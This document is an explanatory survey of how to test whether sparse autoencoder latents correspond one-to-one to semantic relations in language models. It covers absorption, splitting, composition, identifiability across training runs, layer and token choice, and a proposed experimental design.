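# Whether sparse autoencoder latents correspond one-to-one to semantic relations, and how to test it

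## Relations, latents and what a one-to-one match would mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that converts the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into a long list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero. Researchers call the entries in this list latents. The numbers inside a language model are hard for a person to interpret individually, but many latents respond to something recognisable. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) mentions latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script. Users of SAEs have often hoped that each latent would correspond to exactly one concept and each concept to exactly one latent. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a modified way of training SAEs, describes this mapping as the ideal.

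Semantic relations are a demanding case for one-to-one matching. A relation is a type of link between two things, such as "birth city" or "employer". If one latent stood for "birth city" and nothing else, a person could tell from its value whether a model was working on a question about birth city, and might change the question by changing that value. Whether such a latent exists is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on what "stands for" and "one" mean, which published claims often leave vague.

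### Facts, activation vectors and superposition

Facts are often written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, birth city, Warsaw). Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, use the example (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). The triple (Carol Jantsch, plays the instrument, tuba) is a different fact with the same relation.

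A language model represents text as lists of numbers, not as triples. It breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds one list of numbers per token, called an activation vector. In Pythia-160M, a small open model much used in this research, each vector has 768 entries. Many researchers work on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. An activation vector would then be roughly a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present.

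A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model clearly uses more concepts than that. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and their directions overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case. Two concepts, each present independently with probability p, share a single number h. The first adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1, so a positive h means that the first concept is present and a negative h means that the second is. This rule fails only when both are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability p². If each concept is present 1% of the time, the rule recovers about 99% of the variance of each. A purely linear readout of h recovers at most half, however rare the concepts are.

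Superposition therefore works when concepts are rare and whatever reads them can ignore small amounts of interference. It is also one explanation for why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concepts stored at right angles are rotated together by 45 degrees, both will show up in every neuron even though they don't overlap.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

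An SAE tries to undo the overlap. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector x they compute

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

where W and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. The vector z holds the activations of the latents, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. There are many more latents than entries in x. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, used 4,096 latents for the 768 entries of Pythia-160M.

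The decoder line is easier to interpret as a sum, x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where d₁, d₂, … are the columns of D. Each latent i has an activation zᵢ, which measures how strongly it fires on the input, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which is scaled by zᵢ and added to the reconstruction. The encoder determines when a latent fires and the decoder determines what it adds, so a description that fits one may not fit the other. Several of the failures below come from this mismatch.

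Training adjusts all four sets of parameters to make the following loss small over a large number of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes latent activity, weighted by the constant λ. Some SAEs replace the second term with a hard limit. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero (Nelson and colleagues used k = 40).

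The loss is calculated from the activation vector, its reconstruction and the amount of latent activity, without any labels for human concepts such as "birth city". A latent for "birth city" will appear if it helps to reconstruct activation vectors with little activity, but training will favour a less intelligible arrangement if that gives a lower loss. AlignSAE changes this by using labels to reserve a latent for each named relation.

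Which latents a search finds also depends on the type of SAE. Hindupur and colleagues show that each common type has a built-in assumption about how concepts lie in activation space. In SAEs that use ReLU or its variant JumpReLU, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so these SAEs can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. TopK SAEs can isolate concepts only if the concepts differ in angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions. Failing to find relation latents in one type of SAE is therefore weak evidence about other types, and even weaker evidence about the language model itself.

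### Relation, value or fact

Suppose a latent fires when a model reads "The birth city of Marie Curie is". There are at least three things it might represent. It might mark which relation the question asks about. It might mark the value of an attribute, in this case city = Warsaw (a latent for country = Japan would be of the same sort). Or it might mark the whole fact, with Curie, birth city and Warsaw together. One question can't separate these, but four can:

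| Question | Latent for the relation "birth city" | Latent for the value "Warsaw" | Latent for the whole fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie's birth city? | fires | fires | fires |
| Benoit Mandelbrot's birth city? (also Warsaw) | fires | fires | silent |
| Albert Einstein's birth city? (Ulm) | fires | silent | silent |
| The capital of Poland? | silent | fires | silent |

If most subjects in a test set for "birth country" are Japanese, a latent for Japan will look like a latent for the relation.

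Word order matters too. These language models process text from left to right, so in "Marie Curie's birth city is" the model reaches the token "Curie" before the words that specify the relation. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) summarises earlier work that divides factual recall into stages. In the early and middle layers, the model adds many of the subject's attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation travels separately to the last position in the prompt, where attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between tokens) extract the attribute that fits. A latent that fires on "Curie" in this prompt may represent Warsaw, Poland or physics, but it can't represent which relation the prompt asks about, because those words come later.

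### A relation may be a map

Even a latent that marks the relation perfectly need not have anything to do with finding the answer. Hernandez and colleagues asked what a model computes on its way from a subject to the object of a relation. Write s for the activation vector at the subject's last token and o for the final vector from which the model reads off its answer. For a good many relations they found that

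o ≈ Ws + b

where the matrix W (a different one from the encoder's) and the vector b depend on the relation and not on the subject. They took both from the model itself, by averaging over eight examples how o responds to small changes in s, and then made W steeper by a constant factor. The test was whether this map picks the same first token of the answer as the full model does for new subjects. Of 47 relations, 48% had a map that succeeded for a majority of subjects.

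Dropping the matrix and adding a fixed vector to s did clearly worse. This is the comparison that bears on latents, because a latent that fires with strength z adds z times its decoder direction, which is the same for every subject. "Plays the instrument" has to lead to a trumpet for Miles Davis and a tuba for Carol Jantsch, and no fixed vector can supply that difference. It has to come from information the model already has about each player. So a single latent may signal that the question is about an instrument, and later layers may respond by looking the instrument up, but the latent doesn't contain the mapping from players to instruments.

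How well the linear map works varies widely between relations. Hernandez and colleagues found that no linear method agreed with the model on more than 6% of subjects for "company CEO", although the model they mostly used, GPT-J, correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. On the more recent OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues measured agreement of 87.5% for the capital of a country and 7.5% for a person's father. They then tried to predict these rates without using the relation. They placed each subject in the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and measured how prominent the model's eventual answer already was in the subject's vector. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the linear map's success rate. They interpret this to mean that linearity is largely a property of the subject's representation, and less of the relation. The success rates are somewhat inflated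 because the team chose the layer and the scaling on the same subjects they scored, but that can hardly explain a gap of 80 points.

This suggests that two relations could have equally clean latents and still behave differently when those latents are manipulated. A country's capital is easy to read from the country's vector, so a signal to retrieve it may be enough. A person's vector may contain little information about their father for such a signal to retrieve.

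### The one-to-one claim

The claim can now have a precise form. Take a finite list of relations R and the set U of latents in one SAE, and collect all the pairs (r, u) in which latent u fires for relation r. (How often and how strongly it must fire for the pair to count is a matter of scoring, and a strict score will give fewer pairs than a lenient one.) The relations and latents match one to one if two conditions hold:

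- One latent per relation: each relation in R belongs to exactly one pair.
- One relation per latent: no latent belongs to more than one pair.

The pairs then form an injective function from R into U, meaning that no two relations map to the same latent. Most latents will have no matching relation, which is fine because an SAE with 16,000 latents must also represent punctuation and much else. A binding is such a match between one relation and one latent that is also stable, meaning that it holds for new subjects and new wordings.

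Picking the most active latent for each relation isn't enough to show a one-to-one match. Some latent is always the most active, but its lead may be tiny, with a dozen others firing too. The most active latent for "birth city" may also fire at half strength on every question about employers, and a procedure that records only the top latent for each relation will miss this.

The two conditions are a special case of a more general scheme by Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They argue that researchers have piled up measures of SAE quality without first settling what latents are for. Their answer is that latents should serve as atomic interpretable units, meaning units to which an explanation can assign responsibility directly, without breaking them down further. The word "Socrates" in a syllogism fails as such a unit. If an explanation credits a model's conclusion to that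 token, nobody can tell whether the person's name mattered, or the token's role as the subject of a premise, or the capital letter. From this aim Zhang and Wang derive five criteria:

- non-redundancy: a concept has only one latent;
- completeness: every concept has a latent;
- monosemanticity: a latent has only one concept;
- no dead units: every latent is in use;
- per-input sparsity: few latents fire on any one input.

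A one-to-one match between relations and latents requires only the first three criteria. Non-redundancy and completeness together give "one latent per relation", and monosemanticity gives "one relation per latent", at least for the relations on the list. The last two criteria are not needed, because a latent that never fires for any relation on the list may represent something else, and because sparsity concerns whether a person can understand the explanation. Zhang and Wang add that their criteria are necessary but not sufficient for causal use, since a latent can meet all of them without later layers of the model using it.

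They also note that nobody can check monosemanticity directly without a fixed set of concepts and known links between concepts and units. Most uses of SAEs lack such a set, so researchers instead ask a language model to describe a latent and then predict its behaviour from the description. Monosemanticity is easier to test for relations because the list of relations is short and every question is labelled.

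Their survey of more than 600 SAEs gives some reason to expect problems with a one-to-one match. They ranked latents by the share of total activation each one contributes, then asked a language model to put three unseen examples in order of activation, given only a description of the latent. The model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that contribute most and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small but held up under several checks. Redundancy differed more, with latents in the top quarter having 1.64 times as many near-duplicates, by decoder direction, as the average active latent.

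### How finely to cut the relations

Both conditions depend on the list R, and there is no neutral way to draw it up. Birthplace can be one relation or two (birth city and birth country). Suppose an SAE has one latent that fires on all questions about where a person was born. If R is (birthplace, employer), that latent matches one relation. If R is (birth city, birth country, employer), the same latent violates "one relation per latent". If the SAE instead had separate latents for birth city and birth country, they would fail to match one-to-one under the first list but would match under the second.

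Researchers make such choices without comment when they build real data sets. Hernandez and colleagues treat a person's father and mother as separate relations in their data set, and do the same with a landmark's country and continent. They also separate a country's capital from its largest city, two relations that have the same answer for France but different answers for Australia.

Zhang and Wang describe the same difficulty in terms of the number of latents. Suppose a given layer has a correct number of concepts, n, and the SAE has m latents. If m is smaller than n, the SAE must leave out some concepts or use some latents for several concepts. If m is larger than n, some latents must be dead or several must share a concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses sets to make the first half of this point, that giving each concept its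 own unit requires at least as many units as concepts. Nobody knows n, and engineers choose m largely based on compute and reconstruction quality, so it would be a coincidence if the SAE's latents matched the level of detail in a particular list of relations.

A tester therefore has to fix the list of relations before looking at any latents. Otherwise the tester can redescribe every failure as a success, by splitting a relation that matches two latents into two finer relations, or merging two relations that share a latent into a broader one.

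### How the match fails

Only some mismatches between latents and relations are a matter of granularity. The literature names several patterns of mismatch, which are worth distinguishing because they break different conditions for a one-to-one match and need different checks.

**Splitting** occurs when several latents each cover part of one concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents in the model Gemma-2-2B that respond to the first letter of a word. In one SAE they found two latents for the letter L, one for the capital and one for the lower case. They detected splitting with small classifiers limited to a few latents. If allowing one more latent raises the classifier's F1 score (which reflects both missed cases and false alarms) by more than 0.03, the concept has probably split. They don't consider this kind of splitting much of a problem,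 since both latents are easy to recognise.

A split does not always reflect a real distinction in the model. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues, who generated artificial data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. An SAE with 1,000 randomly constructed latents, which broke the two clusters into fragments, achieved a lower loss than the best SAE with two latents for every sparsity penalty up to about 7.

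Zhang and Wang describe a variant they call sharding, in which latents with nearly the same decoder direction fire in different contexts. In their example, from an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 would mean identical). The latents fired 316 and 57 times in total, but only 7 times together. Relations seem vulnerable to sharding too. An SAE could easily have one latent for "birth city" in direct questions and another for "birth city" in sentences with a blank at the end. A test that used a single wording would find only one of them, and the match would look perfect.

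**Absorption** is harder to spot. A general latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should, because a more specialised latent fires instead. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on many words beginning with S but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction contained a component of the "starts with S" direction. That component was about a fifth the size of the one in the main latent, but the specialised latent fired about five times as strongly, which made up the difference. Switching off the specialised latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but had no significant effect when the team first removed the "starts with S" component from it.

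The sparsity penalty is enough to produce this, as a small calculation adapted from Shi and colleagues shows. Let v be the direction of a general concept and w the direction of a special one, at right angles and of length 1, and let the special concept occur only together with the general one. The activation vector is then v when the general concept occurs alone and v + w when both occur. Ideally, one latent would have the direction v and the other w. Both would fire with strength 1 on v + w, and the penalty there would be 2λ. But if the second latent's decoder direction is v + w instead, and the first latent doesn't fire when the second does, the reconstruction is still perfect in every case and the penalty on v + w drops to λ. Requiring decoder directions to have length 1 doesn't prevent this, because the second latent then has to fire with strength √2 and the penalty is about 1.41λ, still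 less than 2λ.

Chanin and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained an SAE with four latents on toy data built from four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When they changed one concept so that it occurred only in the presence of another, the latent for the more general concept stopped firing wherever the dependent concept was present. In real language models they found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 0.35, as a share of the words whose first letter an ordinary linear classifier gets right. The thresholds behind that rate are hand-picked, and the team thinks the measure is more likely to understate absorption than overstate it.

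All of these measurements concern spelling. Extending them to relations is an inference, but the conditions for the same problem are present. A question about a birth city is always also a question about a place. A very common question, such as the one about the capital of France, might well get its own latent, and the latent for "capital" would then fail to fire on it.

**Composition** fuses two independent concepts into one latent. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent for "red triangle" in place of one for "red" and one for "triangle". The sparsity penalty again encourages this, because one latent fires instead of two, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that this incentive applies when two factors often occur together. Researchers can look for composition by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Bussmann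 and colleagues did this and found, as Chanin and colleagues report, that a latent for "Einstein" split into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Shi and colleagues describe a later, similar study in which 2,304 second-level latents explained 55% of the variance among 49,152 decoder directions, with about four latents active per direction. A latent for a whole fact, if there is one, would be a composition of a subject and a relation.

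**Mixed latents** respond to two or more concepts that a person would keep apart. This can happen when an SAE has too few latents and merges concepts that tend to occur together, which some researchers call hedging. It can also happen when too few latents may fire at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive the point at which merging pays for a family of related concepts. Suppose k members of the family are present at once, each made up of a shared direction plus a part of size α that is its own, and each active latent costs λ. Separate latents cost kλ and reconstruct everything. A single shared latent costs λ and loses the individual parts, an error of kα². The shared latent is cheaper when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). In simulations the switch came within 15% of that value in all 30 settings tested. (Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption too, although here the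 specific latents give way to the general one.)

A test question usually involves one relation at a time, and the formula implies that merging never helps when k = 1. But SAEs train on ordinary text, where a single sentence of a biography can include a birth city, a birth country and a date, so relations that a test presents separately may have appeared together in training.

The following table is invented. It gives the number of questions, out of 100 for each relation, on which each of five latents fires.

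| Relation | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Latent D | Latent E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| birth city | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| birth country | 88 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| employer | 0 | 0 | 55 | 45 | 0 |

Latent A is mixed. It fires for both birth city and birth country, so its firing doesn't show which one a question is about. Its count of 88 reflects absorption. The 12 questions it misses all have Japanese subjects, and latent B, which fires for Japanese birth countries, fires on them instead. Latents C and D split "employer", with C firing on direct questions and D on sentences with a blank. Latent E is a composition. It fires on the 20 birth-city questions whose subject is a physicist but not on questions about a physicist's employer, so it represents neither physicists nor birth cities alone.

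Four of the five latents fire for only one relation, so a test that counts latents would report that 80% of them are specific. But two latents fire for each of the three relations (A and E for birth city, A and B for birth country, C and D for employer), so no relation belongs to exactly one pair and the number of bindings is zero. The entries 12, 45 and 20 also look alike in the table, and only a record of each question's subject and wording can show that they come from absorption, splitting and composition.

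### When two autoencoders must agree

A binding found in one SAE may be missing from another trained on the same model and data, because training starts from random weights and can end with different latents. Identifiability theory studies when this can't happen. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent runs, given unlimited data, must learn approximately the same decoder directions and the same activations on almost every input, apart from the order and signs of the latents.

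They prove that this holds under conditions which, put informally, are these:

- Both SAEs reconstruct the activation vectors with small error.
- Latents that fire on the same input, or on any two inputs taken together, have decoder directions close to right angles with one another.
- The patterns of firing are varied enough. In particular, for each latent there are pairs of inputs that have that latent in common and no other.
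- Within each pattern, the strengths of the activations vary over some range.

As the reconstruction error goes to zero, so does the disagreement.

The condition on varied firing can fail when relations form a hierarchy. For example, an SAE might have one latent for "asks for a place" and another for "asks for a birth city", both of which fire on birth-city questions. Any two inputs that share the second latent also share the first, so no pair shares only the second, and the condition fails. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for this dictionary, even though it is the one a person would find most natural.

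They also show that, for some dictionaries, two SAEs with identical decoder directions but different encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still have different latents fire on some inputs. Comparing decoder directions between runs, the usual check, therefore doesn't show whether the latents fire on the same questions.

The experiments support this. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs repeatedly on layer 12 of Pythia-160M and paired up the latents of different runs. The decoder directions of paired latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of latents that fired on a given input overlapped by only 0.40, on a scale where 1 means the same set. With 40 latents active in each SAE, about 23 were in common. A version that allows negative activations raised the overlap to 0.63. Another, with a more powerful encoder, had the lowest reconstruction error of all but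 an overlap of only 0.38, so better reconstruction alone didn't make the runs agree more.

Other measurements look more reassuring. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison by Leask and colleagues of two SAEs with 3,072 latents each, in which 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. But that comparison used only decoder directions, and two latents with similar directions may still fire on different inputs. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that latents that don't recur carry little of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction.

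A binding observed in a single SAE is therefore a finding about that SAE alone until someone retrains it and compares when the latents fire as well as their directions. Even agreement between runs would not show that the latents are the relations a person has in mind. The sparsity incentive that drives absorption is present in every run, so two SAEs can agree closely on a latent that fails to fire in the same cases where it should. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis by Cui and colleagues (2025) of artificial data with known true concepts, in which even SAEs with the lowest possible loss recover those concepts only if the concepts meet stringent sparsity conditions.

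## Choosing the facts, the questions and the place to measure

If every question about a birth city contains the word "born", a latent for that word and a latent for the relation will get the same score, and no later statistics can separate them. A good test therefore depends largely on choices made before scoring, including which facts, relations and wordings to use, and at which token and layer to read the SAE.

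### Facts the model can recall

Researchers usually discard facts that the model gets wrong. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in the model itself, not in an SAE, that respond to a single relation. They searched only on prompts where the first two tokens of the model's answer were correct, reasoning that such neurons should be active when the model retrieves the right object. For *RAVEL*, a data set for testing whether a method can separate an entity's attributes, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) kept the entities and wordings on which Llama2-7B did best, which left average accuracies of 94% to 97%.

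This filter matters most when the tester changes a latent and looks at the answer, since a model can't switch from a person's birth city to their employer if it can't name the employer. It is less clearly needed when the tester only records which latents fire. A model may process a question as being about a birth city even if it can't name the city, so a latent that fires despite a wrong answer is still some evidence for a match. But a latent that doesn't fire when the answer is wrong is only weak evidence against a match, because the model may not have processed the question as being about a birth city.

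A model can also give a correct answer by guessing. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model may place Astrid Lindgren's birth in Sweden because her name sounds Swedish. It may also answer "London" for an unknown Adam Doe because "London" often follows "was born in". They inspected 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, from a data set that many interpretability studies use. They judged that 510 were likely to rest on such shortcuts and that 365 were too obscure for the model to have memorised. To check for guessing, they required an answer to be among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. They also used invented names to see what the model answers when there is no fact to recall. Guessed and recalled answers depended on different parts of the models, so a tester who mixes them can also end up measuring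 in the wrong place.

Guessing is easier when a relation has few possible answers. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) gives this as a possible reason for high accuracy on people's religion, which had only eight answers in the paper's data.

If the model fails a question about a subject, it is better to drop every question about that subject than just the failed one. Suppose the model answers employer questions correctly for scientists but not for athletes. Dropping only the failed questions would leave both scientists and athletes in the birth-city questions but only scientists in the employer questions, so a latent for scientists would look partly like a latent for employers.

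### What else could make a latent fire

The most obvious alternative explanation for a latent that seems to encode a relation is that it responds to a trigger word. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied latents that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They took a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent and inserted them into text with no reasoning in it. This activated 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and data. For each remaining latent, they had a language model write texts that activated it despite containing no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. No latent passed all the tests.

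They also give a reason to expect this from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a concept always comes with one fixed cue, which has its own direction, while the rest of its content varies over many directions. If the decoder directions are at right angles, the penalty λ shrinks each activation by λ/2 and sets any smaller than that to zero. Take a cue of strength 1 and other content of total size 1, spread over 100 directions at about 0.1 each. With λ = 0.6, the cue keeps an activation of 0.7, while their bound implies that less than 0.3% of the other content's squared size remains on average. They intended this stylised model as an aid to reasoning, but if a relation nearly always appears with the same word, the penalty could likewise preserve the word and remove most of the relation's other content.

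The main control is to select latents on some wordings and test them on others with different trigger words. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions about invented people. For a person's employer, the training questions included "Who does X work for?" and the test questions included "What is X's employer?" The wordings were less distinct for a person's major, where the training question "What is X's field of study?" and the test question "What field did X study in?" share the words "field" and "study". A tester can also put the trigger word in a question about something else, such as "Where did Marie Curie, who was born in 1867, work?" A latent for the birth-city relation should not activate at the end of this question.

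A latent might instead represent the type of answer. If "birth city" is the only relation on the list with a city as its answer, a latent for "the answer is a city" will pass every test of specificity. The remedy is to include pairs of relations that share an answer type. Huang and colleagues included latitude and longitude partly because both have numbers as answers. Yang and colleagues included both birth city and work city, but only one relation with a date as its answer (birth date) and only one with a field of study (major). On their questions, a latent for either of those two relations would look the same as a latent for its answer type.

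The subject of a question can also reveal the relation. In Liu and colleagues' data, different relations had almost entirely different subjects, so a neuron that responded to companies would help pick out questions about company CEOs. The exceptions were the relations for a person's mother and father, which shared many subjects. Of the 3,000 neurons selected for each of these two relations, 2,053 were the same, but since the relations also share an answer type, the overlap doesn't show what the neurons respond to. Pairing every subject with every relation ensures that the subject carries no information about which relation a question concerns.

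Testing on new subjects is still necessary. Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labels, to predict Nobel laureates' birth years from the activation vector at the end of their names. Its accuracy was 100% on new wordings about the same people and 1% on new people, so it had apparently memorized individual laureates. The probe predicted a value rather than a relation, but a latent chosen using a small group of people could fail in the same way. Yang and colleagues used the same people in their training and held-out wordings, so that comparison doesn't test for this failure.

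Correlated relations are harder. The biographies used by Yang and colleagues draw on a list of companies with their headquarters cities, so employer and work city tend to go together. If a model finds someone's work city by first retrieving their employer, a latent for "employer" will rightly fire on questions about work city. Liu and colleagues saw signs of such a dependence in sport. Switching off the neurons for which sport a person plays hurt answers about the person's playing position, but switching off the neurons for position didn't hurt answers about the sport. To break the link, a tester can include people who work for the same employer in different cities. Their employer doesn't determine their city, so an employer latent that still fires on questions about their work city is probably not specific to employers.

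Matched pairs of questions control for several of these factors at once. "What is Marie Curie's birth city?" and "What is Marie Curie's work city?" have the same subject, grammar and answer type, so none of these can explain why a latent fires on only one of the questions. The word "birth" still could, so the comparison has to be repeated with wordings that avoid it.

### Which token to read

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested when information about the relation and the subject reaches the last position of a prompt. They stopped that position from drawing information from other tokens at selected layers. Blocking the tokens that express the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The relation had its effect at earlier layers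 than the subject.

Huang and colleagues measured at the last token of the subject. That suits a study of attributes, but it doesn't suit a study of relations when the relation comes after the subject, as in "Marie Curie's birth city", because the model has not read the relation yet. In "Where was Marie Curie born?" the model has already read "Where" by that token, so the same latent could pass with one word order and fail with another. Measuring at tokens after the subject has a different problem. *Summing Up the Facts* reports that some information about the subject had already spread to the relation's tokens before the last one, so a latent that fires on those tokens may be responding to the subject rather than the relation.

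The end of the question is usually the best place to measure, because the model has processed both subject and relation but hasn't begun to answer. The final token should be the same for every question. Liu and colleagues ended their prompts with "Answer:", which prevents a latent from scoring well just because one relation's questions end in "born". One token later, the input includes the first piece of the answer, so a latent for Warsaw can fire because the model has just produced "Warsaw".

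Some studies measure across the whole text instead of choosing one token. Ma and colleagues took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Diera and Scherp (2026) studied relations between words, such as synonymy, in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* and averaged activation vectors over all tokens. With either method, a response to a single trigger word can become a score for the whole question.

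### Which layer to read

Even at the last token, the layer determines what a latent can represent. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, copied the vectors at the last token of one prompt into another, from the first layer up to a chosen one. Suppose the first prompt asks for the capital of France and the second for the currency of Japan. If only the relation is copied, the model should answer "Tokyo", and if the subject comes along, it should answer "Paris". For questions about capitals, the results in a 32-layer model were:

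| Last layer copied | Answers with the new subject's capital ("Tokyo") | Answers with the original capital ("Paris") |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5–8 | 7.5% | 0% |
| 9–17 | 88.3% | 3.5% |
| 18–32 | 3.3% | 94.1% |

The other nine relations followed the same pattern. A latent read at layer 12 of this model therefore has a fair chance of representing the relation alone. At layer 25, the vector also carries the subject, so a latent that fires there might represent the subject, the answer or a mixture.

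Measuring at too early a layer is also a mistake. Yang and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each layer of a 12-layer GPT-2, with one latent reserved for each of six relations. At layer 0, the right latent was the most active of the six on 24% of questions, compared with 17% expected by chance. At layer 6, it was the most active on all of them. Because these latents were trained on labels, their failure at layer 0 is stronger evidence that the relation was hard to read there than an ordinary SAE's failure would be.

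Middle layers are a sensible starting point, but no single layer is right for every model and relation. Diera and Scherp found broad peaks in the middle layers, but the exact position of the peaks was unstable. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports that latents that fire very often shift from representing structure in early layers to meaning in middle layers and the coming output in the final layers. A tester should compare layers using the data for selecting latents, and choose one before looking at the test data. With 16,000 latents in each of 32 layers, there are more than half a million candidates, and some will fit a small set of questions by chance.

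### Checking the reconstruction

A missing latent may only mean that the SAE has lost the relevant information. To check this, the tester runs each question twice, once normally and once with the activation vector x replaced by the SAE's reconstruction x̂, and compares the share of correct answers for each relation. If accuracy on birth years falls from 95% to 40%, the SAE has discarded information the model needs to answer those questions, and the lack of a birth-year latent is weak evidence about the model itself.

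The check can fail. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) reports that replacing the original vectors with their reconstructions harmed the model's knowledge of which country and continent a city is in. Average reconstruction error is not a substitute for this check. In the SAEs of Yang and colleagues, this error was about 1,100 times larger at layer 6 than at layer 0, yet layer 6 had by far the better relation latents.

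Replacing the vectors at all tokens makes the check stricter than replacing only the last one. If the tester replaces only the last token's vector, later layers can still get the relation from the question's other tokens, and the model may answer correctly even with a useless reconstruction. The tester can also run the model with the average activation vector in place of x̂. If the model still answers correctly, the check can't detect lost information.

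### Reversed questions

Reversing "Where was Marie Curie born?" gives "Who was born in Warsaw?", which concers the same link but asks for a person. Reversal is a useful test because it changes the answer type, so a latent for "the answer is a city" should stop firing. Testers have to decide in advance whether the two directions count as one relation, because that determines whether a latent for "birth city" should still fire. The reversed question also needs a single answer, which this example lacks because many people were born in Warsaw.

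Models are often worse at reversed questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only questions with one clear answer. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones about facts it could complete in their original context. When the models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. The models seem to have stored the link but couldn't always retrieve it in reverse.

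So if a latent doesn't fire on a reversed question, it might represent only the direction from person to city, or it might represent the relation in both directions while the model fails to start the retrieval. Changing the latent and checking the answer doesn't help much either, because a model that can't recall the person has no correct answer to give. Reversed questions are therefore useful only where the model answers them, and their results should be kept separate from those for direct questions. Giving the model a list of choices avoids the recall failure, but it puts the answer in the prompt, where latents for that person can fire.

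Unusual wordings raise the same problem. Yang and colleagues had a language model write extra paraphrases, including one about the business where a person "earns their living", but left them out of their main experiments because GPT-2 couldn't reliably answer many of them.

### A small design

Suppose a tester wants to study six relations in 200 people, with four wordings of each question. The relations could be birth city and work city (both answered with a city), birth year and death year (a year), and university and employer (an organisation). The tester starts with a longer list of people and keeps 200 for whom the model answers all 24 questions correctly, including some who share an employer but not a work city. This gives 6 × 200 × 4 = 4,800 questions, all ending in "Answer:".

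For the two city relations, the wordings could be:

| Wording | Birth city | Work city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where was X born? | Where did X work? |
| 2 | In which town was X born? | In which town did X work? |
| 3 | What was X's native city? | In what city was X employed? |
| 4 | Name the city of X's birth. | Name the city of X's employment. |

Wordings 1 and 2 share no telling words with wordings 3 and 4, while "where", "town" and "city" occur for both relations. "Born" can also appear in the questions about birth year, so that a latent for the word would fire on two relations. The tester then splits both people and wordings in half:

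| | Wordings 1 and 2 | Wordings 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People 1–100 | 1,200 questions for selecting latents | 1,200 questions testing new wordings |
| People 101–200 | 1,200 questions testing new people | 1,200 questions testing both at once |

Within the first 1,200 questions, the tester might use 60 people (720 questions) to find the best latent for each relation and the other 40 (480 questions) to choose the layer and the activation level that counts as firing. The tester would leave out the other three groups until those choices are final.

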